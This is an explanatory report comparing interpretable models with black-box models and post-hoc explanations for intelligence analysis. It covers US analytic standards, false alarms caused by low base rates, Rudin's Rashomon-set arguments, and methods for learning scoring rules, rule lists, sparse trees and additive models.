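# Interpretable models versus black boxes with post-hoc explanations in intelligence analysis

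## Prediction tasks in intelligence analysis and what makes a model interpretable

Intelligence analysts turn collected information (intercepted messages, satellite images, agents' reports, public records) into judgements that officials can act on. Agencies now give parts of that work to statistical and machine-learned models, programs that take in data about a person, a country, an image or a document and return a score, a label or a passage of text. An analyst can check some of these models by hand, but others contain billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can trace how they arrive at a particular output. Researchers and officials disagree about whether agencies should rely on untraceable models when someone's liberty, or a decision to go to war, may depend on the result.

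### Five kinds of task

The easiest prediction task to picture is scoring risk from tabular data, meaning data in rows and named columns. A border agency might keep one row per traveller, with columns for route, method of payment and earlier trips, and use a model to turn each row into a number that helps it decide whom to check more closely. Agencies publish little about the scores they use in intelligence work itself, and the nearest recent example comes from law enforcement. According to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded a $125 million contract in September 2026 for services that would make it possible to monitor one million people and identify potentially criminal or fraudulent behaviour before it happens. The agency's spokesperson left open whether and how far the contractor would use AI, so the contract is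 a better example of the task than of any particular model.

Models that warn of political instability also use tabular data, with one row per country per year. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics the CIA has funded since the 1990s, builds models that estimate which countries face civil war or regime collapse within about two years. Several decades of data for the whole world amount to only a few thousand rows.

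The input to object recognition is a grid of pixels with no named columns. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes how Project Maven, a US military programme, applies computer vision to operational imagery, and how software now does much of the video analysis that people once did by hand. Text and speech similarly lack named columns. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses machines to identify speakers and translate across more than 90 languages, so that its analysts can pick the relevant fraction out of millions of intercepted communications. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses large language models to summarise public sources and answer analysts' questions about them.

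All-source assessment is the hardest of the five tasks to reduce to a model. Analysts combine every kind of reporting to judge questions such as whether a government is building a weapon. The best-known failure is the US estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which preceded the 2003 war. Researchers at the National Intelligence University note that it contained statements of confidence that its writers did not explain. The Cipher Brief reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" that helps analysts draft reports and test conclusions.

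### Interpretable models, black boxes and explanations

An interpretable model is built so that a person can follow how its inputs produce its output. A black box is a model whose computation is too complex, or too secret, for a person to follow. Even a ten-line formula is a black box if the vendor who sells it to an agency refuses to disclose it. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces after training. For instance, the method might alter one traveller's record column by column and list the columns that changed the score most. The explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computed, but an unfaithful explanation can still be clear, plausible and persuasive.

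People use "interpretable" to mean at least three things, which the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished in his 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can run the whole model by hand in a reasonable time. A scoring rule meets this standard because it only adds a few whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. An analyst can recompute any score on paper and immediately see what would have changed it. A model's size matters as well as its type, since a person could work through a decision tree with six branches but not one with six thousand.

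In a weaker sense, a model is interpretable if a person can inspect each part and say what it does, even if nobody could hold the whole model in mind. An additive model, which sums one curve per input, is interpretable in this sense. An analyst can look at the curve for "number of earlier trips", see that risk falls up to the fifth trip and then levels off, and ask whether that makes sense. This works only if the inputs are meaningful. If one input is an "anomaly score" from another, untraceable program, its curve is readable but tells the analyst almost nothing.

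The weakest meaning is that people understand only the training procedure. Engineers who train a large neural network can state what data they used, what error they minimised and how the computer adjusted the network at each step. None of that explains why the network labelled a particular truck a missile launcher. A model that people understand only in this sense is still a black box under the definition above, but an official who says "we know how it works" may well mean only this.

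### What the US standards ask of a judgement

Failures before the September 2001 attacks and in the Iraq estimate led Congress to require that someone evaluate the quality of intelligence products, in a 2004 reform act. The result was Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued in 2007. The current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments.

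ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methodologies, including the possibility that an opponent has planted or hidden information. They must say how likely an event is, using one of seven probability bands. "Almost no chance" covers 1 to 5 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80 per cent, and "almost certain" 95 to 99 per cent. Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on the evidence and logic behind the judgement. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence. They must also distinguish information from assumptions, weigh alternative hypotheses, support each judgement with coherent reasoning and acknowledge significant contrary evidence. Actual practice may be looser. One contributor to The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that a tiny percentage of them used the directive's probability scale.

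An analyst can read a model's output of 0.7 as a likelihood and translate it into "likely". The number is not a confidence level in the ICD 203 sense, because it doesn't measure the quality of the training data, and a model trained on poor data can still return 0.99.

The directive does not mention machine learning, so it is open to argument whether "coherent reasoning" requires a model that people can follow. Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*, proposed holding machine outputs to the same standards as human analysis. They called reliance on black boxes potentially disastrous, but named both more interpretable models and post-hoc explanations as ways to supply the logical justification. McMahon (2024), a serving US intelligence analyst, applied the idea to a hypothetical tool that summarises a surveillance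 report in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*. The tool should state that the subject drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, and should cite the report. If it writes only that the subject drove "evasively", it presents an assumption as a fact. McMahon also wants analysts to be able to explain how a tool reached its results, and he adopts a criterion from the US standards institute NIST that explanations should correctly reflect the system's process, which amounts to faithfulness. These are practitioners' proposals, and ICD 203 itself imposes no such duty on a tool.

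ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the newer directive known as ICD 505, does not require an interpretable model, or even an explanation. It does require that intelligence personnel remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and be able to review, challenge and reject what it recommends. Challenging a score is hard without some access to its grounds, though an analyst could point to contrary evidence or to the model's record of errors. Agencies must register their models, audit them periodically and test them for unexpected shifts in performance. They must normally tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Where relevant, designers must build AI so that analysts who use it can comply with ICD 203. Any expectation of interpretability or explanation can come only indirectly, through ICD 203 or the separate guidance on AI ethics that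 agencies must follow.

ICD 505's risk-management rules incorporate those of National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era document that the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded in June 2026, along with its associated guidance. The new memorandum requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", along with testing, evaluation and verification, but does not list explainability. President Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy for national security systems and told the agencies to revise their own rules afterwards. ExecutiveGov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology* reports that ODNI has been working on a policy blueprint and standards for AI adoption. For now, US policy permits all the positions in the debate, though its wording is closest to the position that emphasizes testing.

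### Why intelligence data are hard

Agencies have plenty of raw data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was taking in 70,000 new data points per second in 2023, as another contributor to The Cipher Brief points out. But agencies lack outcomes, meaning cases in which they know what the right answer was.

The events that matter most are rare, and an agency learns the truth about few of them. It investigates the people it already suspects, so it has good records on those people and counts everyone else as harmless by default. Successful prevention also distorts the data, because if diplomats avert a coup, the correct warning is recorded as a false alarm. The small number of confirmed cases then makes any test imprecise. If a model detects 18 of an agency's 20 confirmed cases, its measured detection rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99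 per cent.

A model can also become less accurate because conditions change. A model of instability fitted to Cold War data may mislead in a world without two superpowers. Some of the change is deliberate, which is a problem weather forecasters don't face. Smugglers who find out that paying cash for tickets attracts searches will pay by card. This is gaming, which means changing one's observable features or behaviour to get a better output from a model.

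When threats are rare, most of the people a model flags can be false alarms, even if the model performs exactly as its makers claim. In a population of 10 million people that contains 100 real threats, a model that detects 90 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 90 real threats and about 100,000 other people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
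| Real threats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,089 | 9,899,911 | 10,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged person is a real threat is 90 divided by 100,089, or about 0.09 per cent (roughly one flag in 1,100). That is well below the lower limit of ICD 203's lowest band, "almost no chance". The flag is still useful because it raises the probability ninetyfold from the base rate of 1 in 100,000, and an agency with a cheap and harmless second check could use that. An agency that treated the flag as grounds for detention would be wrong almost every time. To make half the flags correct at the same detection rate, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 111,000.

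The example also shows why accuracy, the share of people whom a model classifies correctly, is a poor measure here. This model's accuracy is 99 per cent, but a model that flags nobody would have an accuracy of 99.999 per cent.

### Ranking and calibration

Researchers therefore tend to report other measures. The most common is AUC, short for "area under the curve", which measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen real threat a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless person, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

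AUC does not depend on how rare the threats are, which makes it convenient for comparing models but easy to misread. The yes-or-no flag in the example has an AUC of about 0.945, which most researchers would consider excellent, yet it produces about 1,100 false alarms for each real threat it finds.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often cases turn out to be real, so that about 10 per cent of the cases it gives a 10 per cent risk are real. A model can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Dividing every probability from a calibrated model by ten makes them all too low but leaves the order of the cases, and so the AUC, unchanged. A model that gives each of 10 million people a risk of 1 in 100,000 is perfectly calibrated if 100 of them are real cases, but it cannot tell any two people apart. Good ranking is enough for an agency that only wants to know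 which thousand files to open first, but an analyst who must write "likely" or "very unlikely" in an assessment needs calibration, which is harder to check than ranking when there are few confirmed outcomes.

### Three views

Some people would allow only interpretable models in high-stakes uses, because analysts can then read the reasoning and find mistakes in it. Others would accept a black box that has passed demanding tests, because they think measured performance is what protects people. A third group takes a middle position and would add post-hoc explanations to the black box, hoping to keep its accuracy and give analysts something they can question.

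The dispute is partly about values, but much of it is about facts. One factual question is how much accuracy, if any, analysts lose by using an interpretable model, and whether the loss differs between a table of travellers and a satellite photograph. Others are how often post-hoc explanations are faithful, whether making a model readable to analysts also reveals its workings to smugglers and foreign services, and whether analysts who can follow a model judge better or only feel more confident.

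## The case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of using only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019) draws its examples mainly from US courts, hospitals and New York's power grid. Much of it argues against the middle position of pairing black boxes with post-hoc explanations.

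### Why explanations must sometimes be wrong

The explanations Rudin has in mind are separate models that imitate the black box. If such a model matched the black box in every case and a person could follow it, an agency could use it instead of the black box. An agency needs both only if they differ somewhere, and wherever they differ, the explanation is wrong about the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the analyst usually can't tell which cases.

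High agreement means even less when threats are rare. The hypothetical border model in the previous section flagged about 1 per cent of travellers. An explanation that said "the model flags nobody" would agree with the model about 99 per cent of the time, yet be wrong about every traveller the model flagged.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produced them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the US data that Rudin studied, so an explanation that uses race could reproduce many of the scores. A judge who relied on it would wrongly believe that the model rated a man as high-risk because he is black.

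This argument works best against explanations that stand in for a whole model. A narrower statement, such as "this traveller's score would have fallen below the threshold if he had paid by card", can be exactly true, and anyone with access to the model can check it by changing that entry and running the model again. Rudin replies that several such statements usually apply to the same person, and that they don't help anyone combine the score with information from outside the database. Those are good reasons to call the statement incomplete, but not false.

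### The COMPAS typing errors

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and its vendor keeps the formula secret. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after his score was calculated from incorrect data. He noticed the mistake on his form only after the decision. He could not get the decision changed because, without the formula, he could not show that the mistake had affected his score.

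The score uses 137 inputs from a questionnaire. If typists get 1 per cent of entries wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 75 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁷). For a rule with three inputs, only about 3 per cent of forms will contain one, and a clerk could recheck all three entries in a minute.

Simple models don't prevent typing errors, though. The same paper mentions a California defendant whose long criminal record someone mistyped into a very simple scoring system. The court released the defendant, who murdered a bystander before the trial. A model with few inputs also tends to give each of them more weight, so one mistake can do more damage. Interpretability makes the mistake easier to find, but only if someone checks for it.

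COMPAS is also better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Rudin herself thinks people could follow the formula if the vendor published it. Rodríguez needed someone to correct the entry and recalculate the score, and an agency can do that with a neural network it owns, even if nobody understands the network. But the agency can't easily look at a strange score from a network and work out which of 137 entries to suspect.

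### Accuracy and the value of reading a model

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate than black boxes, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. Accuracy is the usual defence of black boxes, and in 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA published a chart that showed it falling as models became easier to explain, but Rudin points out that the chart wasn't drawn from data. In Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and the number of past offences predicts reoffending with error rates similar to those of COMPAS. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and a modern black box might beat both. Rudin therefore also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones.

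Rudin's more original point is that understanding a model can make it more accurate. Her team once predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from repair tickets and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. The bigger gains came after power engineers read the simple models and helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. A benchmark on fixed data leaves out this stage, so it may understate what interpretable models can achieve.

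This is one team's account of its own project, and no other team attempted the same task with a black box and post-hoc explanations. Rudin also discusses a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the equipment rather than the patient's lungs. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem, which partly concedes the middle position.

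### The Rashomon argument

Rudin and her collaborators explain why a three-rule list might match a model with thousands of parameters by starting from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect in a set of credit records. Seven types of model, including an eight-layer neural network and an additive model, each classified between 70 and 74 per cent of borrowers correctly, and the models the team examined more closely relied on quite different columns of the data.

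The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a given class whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. In symbols, a model *f* belongs to the set if

L(*f*) ≤ L(*f\**) + θ

where L is the error on the data, *f\** is the model in the class with the lowest error, and θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best.

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) worked out when such a set must contain simple models. Each possible model can be pictured as a point in space, with similar models close together, and the Rashomon set is a region of that space. Suppose every complex model in the region has a simple model within a distance δ, so that a ball of radius δ around any of these complex models contains a simple one. If ten such balls fit inside the region without overlapping, the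 region contains at least ten simple models, all of them accurate because every model in the region is. A bigger region has room for more balls, and therefore for more simple models.

The simple models must therefore be spread throughout the complex class. If they are clustered together, even a large Rashomon set may contain none of them. The proof also assumes that a small change in a model cannot cause a large change in its error. Semenova, Rudin and Parr admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

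A large Rashomon set is also only likely, not certain, to contain a simple model. In one of their examples, a complex class has 100,000 models, of which 1 per cent are good. A simple class of 526 models, drawn from it at random, has at least a 99 per cent chance of including a good one. If only 0.1 per cent are good, the simple class needs 5,156 models for the same chance. They call the example artificial, since nobody picks scoring rules at random, and a real simple class could do better or worse. They advise that if several very different algorithms reach about the same accuracy, the Rashomon set may well be large, and it is worth spending time searching for an interpretable model.

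### Why noise matters

Noise means that the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. For example, two prisoners with identical records leave prison, and the police later arrest only one of them. Noise brings the error rates of different models closer together. Suppose one model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and another in 15 per cent, and chance then reverses 20 per cent of the outcomes. A model with error *e* now has error 0.2 + 0.6*e*, so the two models are wrong in 26 and 29 per cent of cases. The gap has shrunk from five points to three, and more models fall within any fixed tolerance of the best one.

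Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer route from noise to simple models:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable from one sample to the next.
2. Performance on the training data then becomes a worse guide to new cases, and complex models are more likely to learn accidents of the sample.
3. Analysts who test on held-back data notice this and switch to a simpler class of models.
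4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are close to the best one, which makes it likelier that an even simpler model will also do well.

When researchers added noise to four real datasets, the decision trees that did best on held-back data became shallower. Across 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the model class became more complex. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets (sets of models that perform about equally well) rests mostly on experiments, without tight mathematical bounds.

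Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that a large Rashomon effect and a large accuracy gap should not generally occur together, provided that there is enough noise to produce the effect and the simple class can approximate the complex one. She concedes that the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise, such as whether a photograph contains a chair, where the answer does not vary, and that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. Her argument therefore applies much better to risk scores for travellers and forecasts of coups than to identifying trucks in satellite images.

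### How far the argument holds

A complex model can be much more accurate than a simple one even when outcomes are noisy. Suppose ten yes-or-no columns are filled in at random, and the outcome is "yes" whenever an odd number of them contain a yes, except that chance reverses 20 per cent of outcomes. A complex model with enough data could be right 80 per cent of the time. A decision tree that checks nine columns or fewer would do no better than a coin toss, because any column it leaves out can reverse the answer. Rudin's second condition fails here because small trees can't approximate the pattern.

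Real data rarely look like this. A person can also state the pattern in one sentence, so another kind of interpretable model would succeed, but someone has to think of it. Rudin suggests that Breiman believed in the trade-off because he was comparing black boxes to linear models and to poorly optimised decision trees. She calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and she includes additive models. Her claim is about what a skilled team can find with modern software, so an agency that tries one crude scoring rule and gives up has not tested it.

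The amount of data matters too. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes randomness that nobody can remove from uncertainty that better data and methods can reduce. As that uncertainty shrinks, a complex model may start to outperform an interpretable one. This is unlikely to happen soon with a few thousand rows on countries and years. It could happen with data on millions of travellers, although the number of confirmed smugglers would grow far more slowly than the number of rows.

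The noise in the arithmetic above could come from the world or from errors in the agency's own files. If it comes from the files, the better model's true error rate is five points lower, but a test against those files shows a gap of only three. Agencies count most people they never investigated as harmless, so two models might look equal mainly because the test can't detect the difference between them. This limitation gives no reason to think the black box is better.

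The Rashomon effect can also be a problem. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) points out that when many models are equally accurate but process the data differently, it is hard to draw conclusions or automate decisions from any one of them. A border agency might choose one of two equally good rule lists and search a traveller whom the other would have let through. The officer could explain the rule perfectly, but the choice of rule would still be arbitrary. Rudin and colleagues see the variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that best fits what they know. For some datasets, software can now list every good small decision tree (1,365 for one set of COMPAS records). An analyst could count how many of the listed models flag a person and treat a split result as a sign of uncertainty.

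### The burden of proof

Rudin uses the accuracy claim to propose a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. She worries that this rule could discourage useful commercial work if governments applied it too broadly. Her weaker alternative would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

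Agencies with few confirmed outcomes would struggle to establish that two models have "the same level of performance". Suppose a scoring rule detects 16 of 20 known cases, and a black box detects those 16 and two more. Even if the models were equally good, both disagreements would favour the same model half the time. The test can't establish that the black box is better or that the scoring rule is as good, so the choice between them depends on which claim has to be proved. Rudin would put the burden of proof on the black box, but an official concerned about the two cases the scoring rule missed might put it on the scoring rule.

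A serious search can fail to find an interpretable model, but nobody can prove that none exists. Rudin accepts that the search takes computing time and expertise, and that many organisations lack the people to do it. The weaker rule therefore looks easier to enforce, since it requires a documented attempt and lets officials judge whether any extra accuracy from a black box justifies its opacity.

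### What an analyst needs from a model

An intelligence analyst is in much the same position as the judges in Rudin's examples, although she does not discuss intelligence. Both have to defend a conclusion that a model only partly supports. ICD 203 calls for analysts to support judgements with coherent reasoning, and an analyst with a scoring rule can show a sceptical official which points a person received and why. The official can then dispute a particular item. An analyst with a black box can offer its test record, which is evidence of the model's general performance but gives the official nothing to dispute in the individual case.

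Analysts must also combine a score with information that the model lacks. COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current offence, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Suppose a model gives a traveller a 10 per cent chance of being a smuggler, and an informant then gives a tip that is five times as likely to be made about a smuggler as about anyone else. If the tip is independent of the model's inputs, the odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, and the probability to about 36 per cent. If the informant only noticed the cash payment that the model had already counted, the probability should stay close to 10 per cent. An analyst could spot the overlap from a list of the black box's inputs, but an interpretable model would also show how much of the score came from the cash.

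Finally, analysts need to notice when conditions have changed. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed a "good" air-quality rating from a proprietary model while residents were finding ash on their cars. They could see the mistake, but an intelligence agency may wait years for an outcome that shows its model is wrong. If analysts can see that a rule adds two points for paying in cash, they will know to doubt it as soon as a source reports that smugglers have switched to cards. Automated tests for shifts in the data, which ICD 505 already requires, might also detect the switch, but only after enough smugglers have travelled.

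## How scoring rules, rule lists and additive models are built

A panel of experts can decide that paying in cash adds two points to a score, or software can search past records for the best point values. Experts have written scoring rules for about a century. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave American prisoners between 0 and 21 points to predict whether they would succeed on parole. Software that can find the best rule, or nearly the best, is much newer, and Rudin's claims about accuracy depend on such software.

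### A worked example

Suppose an agency uses the following fictional rule to decide which job applicants to interview again about hidden foreign ties.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Undeclared foreign bank account | 2 |
| Unreported foreign travel | 1 |
| Large unexplained payments | 1 |
| Ten or more years of cleared government service | −1 |

An analyst adds up the points, and a formula with an offset of −4 converts the total into a risk:

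risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(total − 4))

The agency can work out every possible answer in advance and print it under the form, so the analyst doesn't need a calculator.

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% |

Each extra point multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7. An applicant with an undeclared account and an unreported trip has 3 points and a risk of about 27 per cent.

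If the account belongs to someone else with the same name, the correct total is 1 and the correct risk is 4.7 per cent. That one wrong entry has moved the applicant from "almost no chance" to "unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale. An analyst surprised by the 27 per cent can see that the account supplied two of the three points, and will check that entry first. If a clerk overlooks a real account, the mistake is harder to catch, because the total falls from 3 to 1 and nobody has a reason to look at the form again.

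### Learning the points from data

Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, introduced RiskSLIM, which chooses the items and their points together. It looks for the rule that minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C × (number of items used)

Here n is the number of past cases, sᵢ is the total for case i plus the offset, and yᵢ is +1 for a real threat and −1 otherwise. The designers choose C and restrict each item's points to small whole numbers, typically from −5 to 5.

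The first part of the formula is the logistic loss, which penalises a rule for giving a low probability to what happened. An applicant to whom the rule assigns a 27 per cent risk adds 1.31 to the sum if he is a threat, but only 0.31 if he isn't. The second part keeps the rule short, since an item is worth including only if it lowers the average loss by more than C.

The whole-number restriction makes this hard to compute. With 50 candidate items and 11 possible values for each, there are about 10⁵² possible rules. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The traditional shortcut is to fit a model with fractional weights, which is easy, and then round them. Ustun and Rudin found that rounding can make predicted risks inaccurate even when the model still ranks cases well. On records of released prisoners, one common rounding method had an AUC, a measure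 of ranking, of 0.692, close to RiskSLIM's 0.699. But its predicted risks differed from the observed ones by 24 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 for RiskSLIM. An analyst who translated the rounded model's risks into "likely" or "unlikely" would often have chosen the wrong word.

RiskSLIM avoids checking every rule by calculating limits on how good whole groups of rules could be. Plotted against the weights, the logistic loss forms a bowl, and a flat plane that touches the bowl at one point lies below it everywhere else. A few such planes therefore give a quick underestimate of the loss. The software divides the possible weights into regions and uses the planes to calculate the lowest value that each region could contain. If even that value is worse than the value for the best rule found so far, it discards the region. When it reaches a new candidate rule with whole-number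 weights, it adds another plane at that point, which makes the underestimate more accurate.

If the software eliminates every alternative, it has proved that its rule is the best on the training data. If it runs out of time, it reports an "optimality gap", the largest proportion by which the best possible rule could improve on the one it found. With a time limit of 20 minutes and a limit of five items, RiskSLIM proved its rule optimal on two of six datasets, while the gap on a set of spam emails was 28 per cent. The proof is most useful when a rule performs badly, because the designers then know that the search didn't cause the problem and that they need to relax the restrictions or find better data.

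Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, gave up this proof in return for speed. Their method has three steps:

1. It builds a model with fractional weights by adding one item at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each stage.
2. It swaps single items in and out to collect other models that fit almost as well.
3. It multiplies each model's weights by a range of constants, rounds them, and keeps the version with the lowest loss.

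Multiplying the weights before rounding them preserves differences that ordinary rounding can erase. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a model's first six weights are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Ordinary rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes three inputs and makes the first no more important than the second. If we multiply the weights by three first, they round to 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The risk table then divides the total by three, so the analyst still adds whole numbers. FasterRisk also rounds the weights one at a time, so that later rounding choices can compensate for earlier ones.

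On the COMPAS records, RiskSLIM reached a 15-minute time limit for every rule with more than two items. FasterRisk finishes within minutes, and Liu and colleagues report that its rules ranked cases better than RiskSLIM's on all six of their datasets. FasterRisk also returns a collection of rules, in effect a sample of the Rashomon set. For breast lesions, two of its rules had AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on held-out data, although one counted an oval shape and the other used a second age threshold instead. An agency could choose from such a collection the rule whose items its clerks find easiest to verify.

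### When experts set the points

Experts still set the points in some widely used rules. A medical panel designed CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk, by giving two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older.

Checklists for violent extremism, such as VERA-2R and the ERG22+ used in English and Welsh prisons, rely on judgement even more. Experts chose the factors, which include grievances and links to extremist groups. The assessor rates each one and then forms an overall view, without adding up points. This is reasonable when there are few confirmed cases. If software had to choose from 50 candidate items using only 20 known attackers, some items would probably match those attackers by chance. But "high risk" has no fixed numerical meaning, so it is difficult to check whether assessors are calibrated.

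Designers can also combine the two approaches. RiskSLIM lets experts forbid negative points for an item, limit the number of items, or allow one item only if another is included. The software then finds the best points within these restrictions. Ustun and Rudin worked this way with Massachusetts General Hospital on a score that predicts seizures in intensive care.

### Rule lists and trees

CORELS does for rule lists what RiskSLIM does for scoring rules. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used it to produce the three-rule list for Broward County that the previous section mentioned:

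- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three past offences, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

The first rule in the list that applies decides the case, so anyone can give the exact reason for a prediction and see the list's oddities. For example, it predicts that a 20-year-old man with no past offences will offend, but predicts the opposite once he turns 21.

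*Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) explains that CORELS balances a rule list's accuracy against its length by minimising the share of people misclassified plus a fixed penalty for each rule. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and the best list so far has three rules and an error rate of 20 per cent, for a combined score of 0.23. The software then considers a list that begins with two other rules, which together already misclassify 22 per cent of people. Later rules can't correct those mistakes, because the first rule that matches a person determines their classification. Every list that begins this way must therefore score at least 0.24, so CORELS can discard them all without examining any.

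Two further bounds speed up the search. A rule that applies to fewer than 1 per cent of people can't correct enough mistakes to justify a penalty of 0.01. If two partial lists contain the same rules in a different order and cover the same people, CORELS needs to keep only the more accurate one. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of people, Angelino and colleagues usually found the best list in seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes.

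This way of measuring error works badly for rare threats, because a list that flags nobody is almost never wrong. No rule could improve on it by enough to justify its penalty. Removing the penalty wouldn't solve the problem, because flagging a group reduces the number of errors only if more than half of its members are real threats. The designers would have to count each missed threat as many errors. Angelino and colleagues note that CORELS could give the two kinds of error different weights, but they don't develop this version.

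GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) applies a similar search to decision trees, with a penalty for each leaf, or end point. Standard tree software is greedy, meaning it picks the most useful first question and never reconsiders it. Suppose smuggling is common when a traveller's paper and online customs forms disagree, but neither form predicts anything alone. Asking about either form first doesn't improve the predictions, so a greedy method can miss the pair, while a search over whole trees can find it. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods and described GOSDT's trees as smaller than greedy ones. They also found that methods that search for very compact models take significantly longer to train.

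GOSDT works on yes-or-no columns, so someone must first convert "number of trips" into questions such as "more than five trips?" Its proof of optimality covers only trees built from those questions. Similarly, the proof for CORELS covers only rule lists built from a prepared set of candidate rules.

### Additive models

The total minus four in the vetting example is the natural logarithm of the odds, or "log-odds". An additive model for yes-or-no outcomes also calculates log-odds, but it replaces each item's fixed points with a curve:

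log-odds = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The intercept β serves as the offset. Each function f₁, f₂ and so on is a curve that converts one column into a contribution. A term such as f₁₂ handles two columns together, which is useful if, for example, paying in cash matters only for one-way tickets. A scoring rule is a special case in which every curve is a single step with a whole-number height.

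The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns its curves by boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. The software grows a small tree that uses only the first column and adds a fraction of the tree's output to that column's curve. It then does the same for each of the other columns and repeats the cycle many times. Because each tree uses a single column, the software can add up all the trees for "number of trips" and draw the result as one curve, which is faithful because it is part of the model.

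The software then has to select pairs of columns, and 20 columns form 190 pairs. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, describe the usual method, FAST, as a greedy shortcut. They instead trained a large black box on the same data, used a post-hoc method to find the combinations of columns it relied on, and gave these to an EBM. Across 79 small datasets, the EBM generally predicted better with these combinations than with FAST's. People can still follow the finished model, even though some of its terms came from a black box. However, some of these terms combine three columns and are much harder to graph than pairs.

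### Curves that are too irregular to check

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that an EBM's curves are often so jagged that practitioners can't compare them with what they know. If the risk curve for age jumps at 41 and drops at 43, an analyst can't easily tell whether this reflects a real pattern or an accident of the sample. The number of plots is also a problem, because the default setting that Koike used allows five pairs for each column. A table with 20 columns could therefore produce 100 two-way maps in addition to its 20 curves.

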